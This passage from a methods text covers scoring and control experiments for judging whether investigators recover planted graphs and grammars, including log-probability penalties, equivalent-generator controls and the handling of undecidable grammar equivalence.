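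The scoring rule should also let an investigator report several candidates without scoring worse than someone who guesses one. One option is to ask for a probability for each candidate and give a penalty of log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability given to the planted one. In the chain example, an investigator who gives each of the three graphs a probability of one third always gets a penalty of 1.58 bits. If the researchers plant all three equally often, giving 90% to one graph and 5% to each of the others leads to an average penalty of 2.93 bits, and no other split has a lower average than the even one. If the class is too large for this method, the investigator can report a set of candidates. The researchers can then record whether the set contains the planted object and how large the set is, since a set of every possible graph would always contain it.

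As a control, researchers can repeat the experiment with an equivalent generator, converting its parameters so that the data distribution stays the same. The investigator's answers should follow the same pattern as before. If they change with the planted generator, there is a leak. If the investigator keeps naming the original generator, the earlier success came from a preference for that answer, not from evidence. The repeat has to include the code that creates and stores the data, since that code may cause a leak.

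The opposite control uses a generator that is almost equivalent. *Checked Program Recovery from Execution Video* (2026) describes a system that recovers programs from videos of their execution, and tests its checker on programs that differ from the original as little as possible, which the checker should reject. For the matched a's and b's, researchers could change the recursion probability from 0.5 to 0.6. If an investigator's answer stays at 0.5, it isn't coming from the model.

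### When nobody can decide equivalence

Researchers know of no general test for weak or distributional equivalence of context-free grammars, so they may be unable either to prove that a recovered grammar is equivalent to the planted one or to find a string that shows it isn't.

*Checked Program Recovery from Execution Video* classes each attempt as recovered, refuted or abstained and reports all three as shares of the total, a rule that suits this situation. Suppose researchers can prove equivalence for 60 of 100 recovered grammars and find a distinguishing string for 25. The success rate is then between 60% and 75%. Leaving out the 15 undecided cases would give 71%, and a method could raise that figure by producing wrong grammars that are too complicated to check.

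Researchers can avoid undecided cases by requiring both the planted generator and the answer to come from a class with a test for equivalence, such as hidden Markov models. Planting a simple grammar isn't enough if the investigator may answer with any grammar. Researchers can also choose a weaker, checkable target, such as requiring the answer to give each string up to a certain length the same probability as the generator does. For the matched a's and b's, checking strings of up to 20 symbols covers all but 1/1,024 of the probability. A grammar that never produces more than eleven a's could still pass, so a pass supports a claim about the likely strings but doesn't show that the recursive rule was recovered.
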